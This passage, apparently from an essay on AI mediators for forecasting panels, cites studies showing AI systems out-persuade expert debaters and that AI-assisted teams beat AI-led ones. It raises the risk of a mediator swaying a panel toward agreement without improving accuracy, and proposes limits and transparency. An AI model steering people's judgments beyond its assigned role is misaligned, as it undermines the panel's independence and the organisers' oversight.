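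The greatest danger is that an AI mediator starts to persuade the panel. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters who had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and length. An AI mediator that argued could therefore bring a panel to agreement without making its forecasts more accurate. Organisers can forbid the mediator to argue for a forecast, limit the length of its messages and publish everything it writes.

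People should probably also stay in charge. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared ways of checking whether social science research can be reproduced. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without it.
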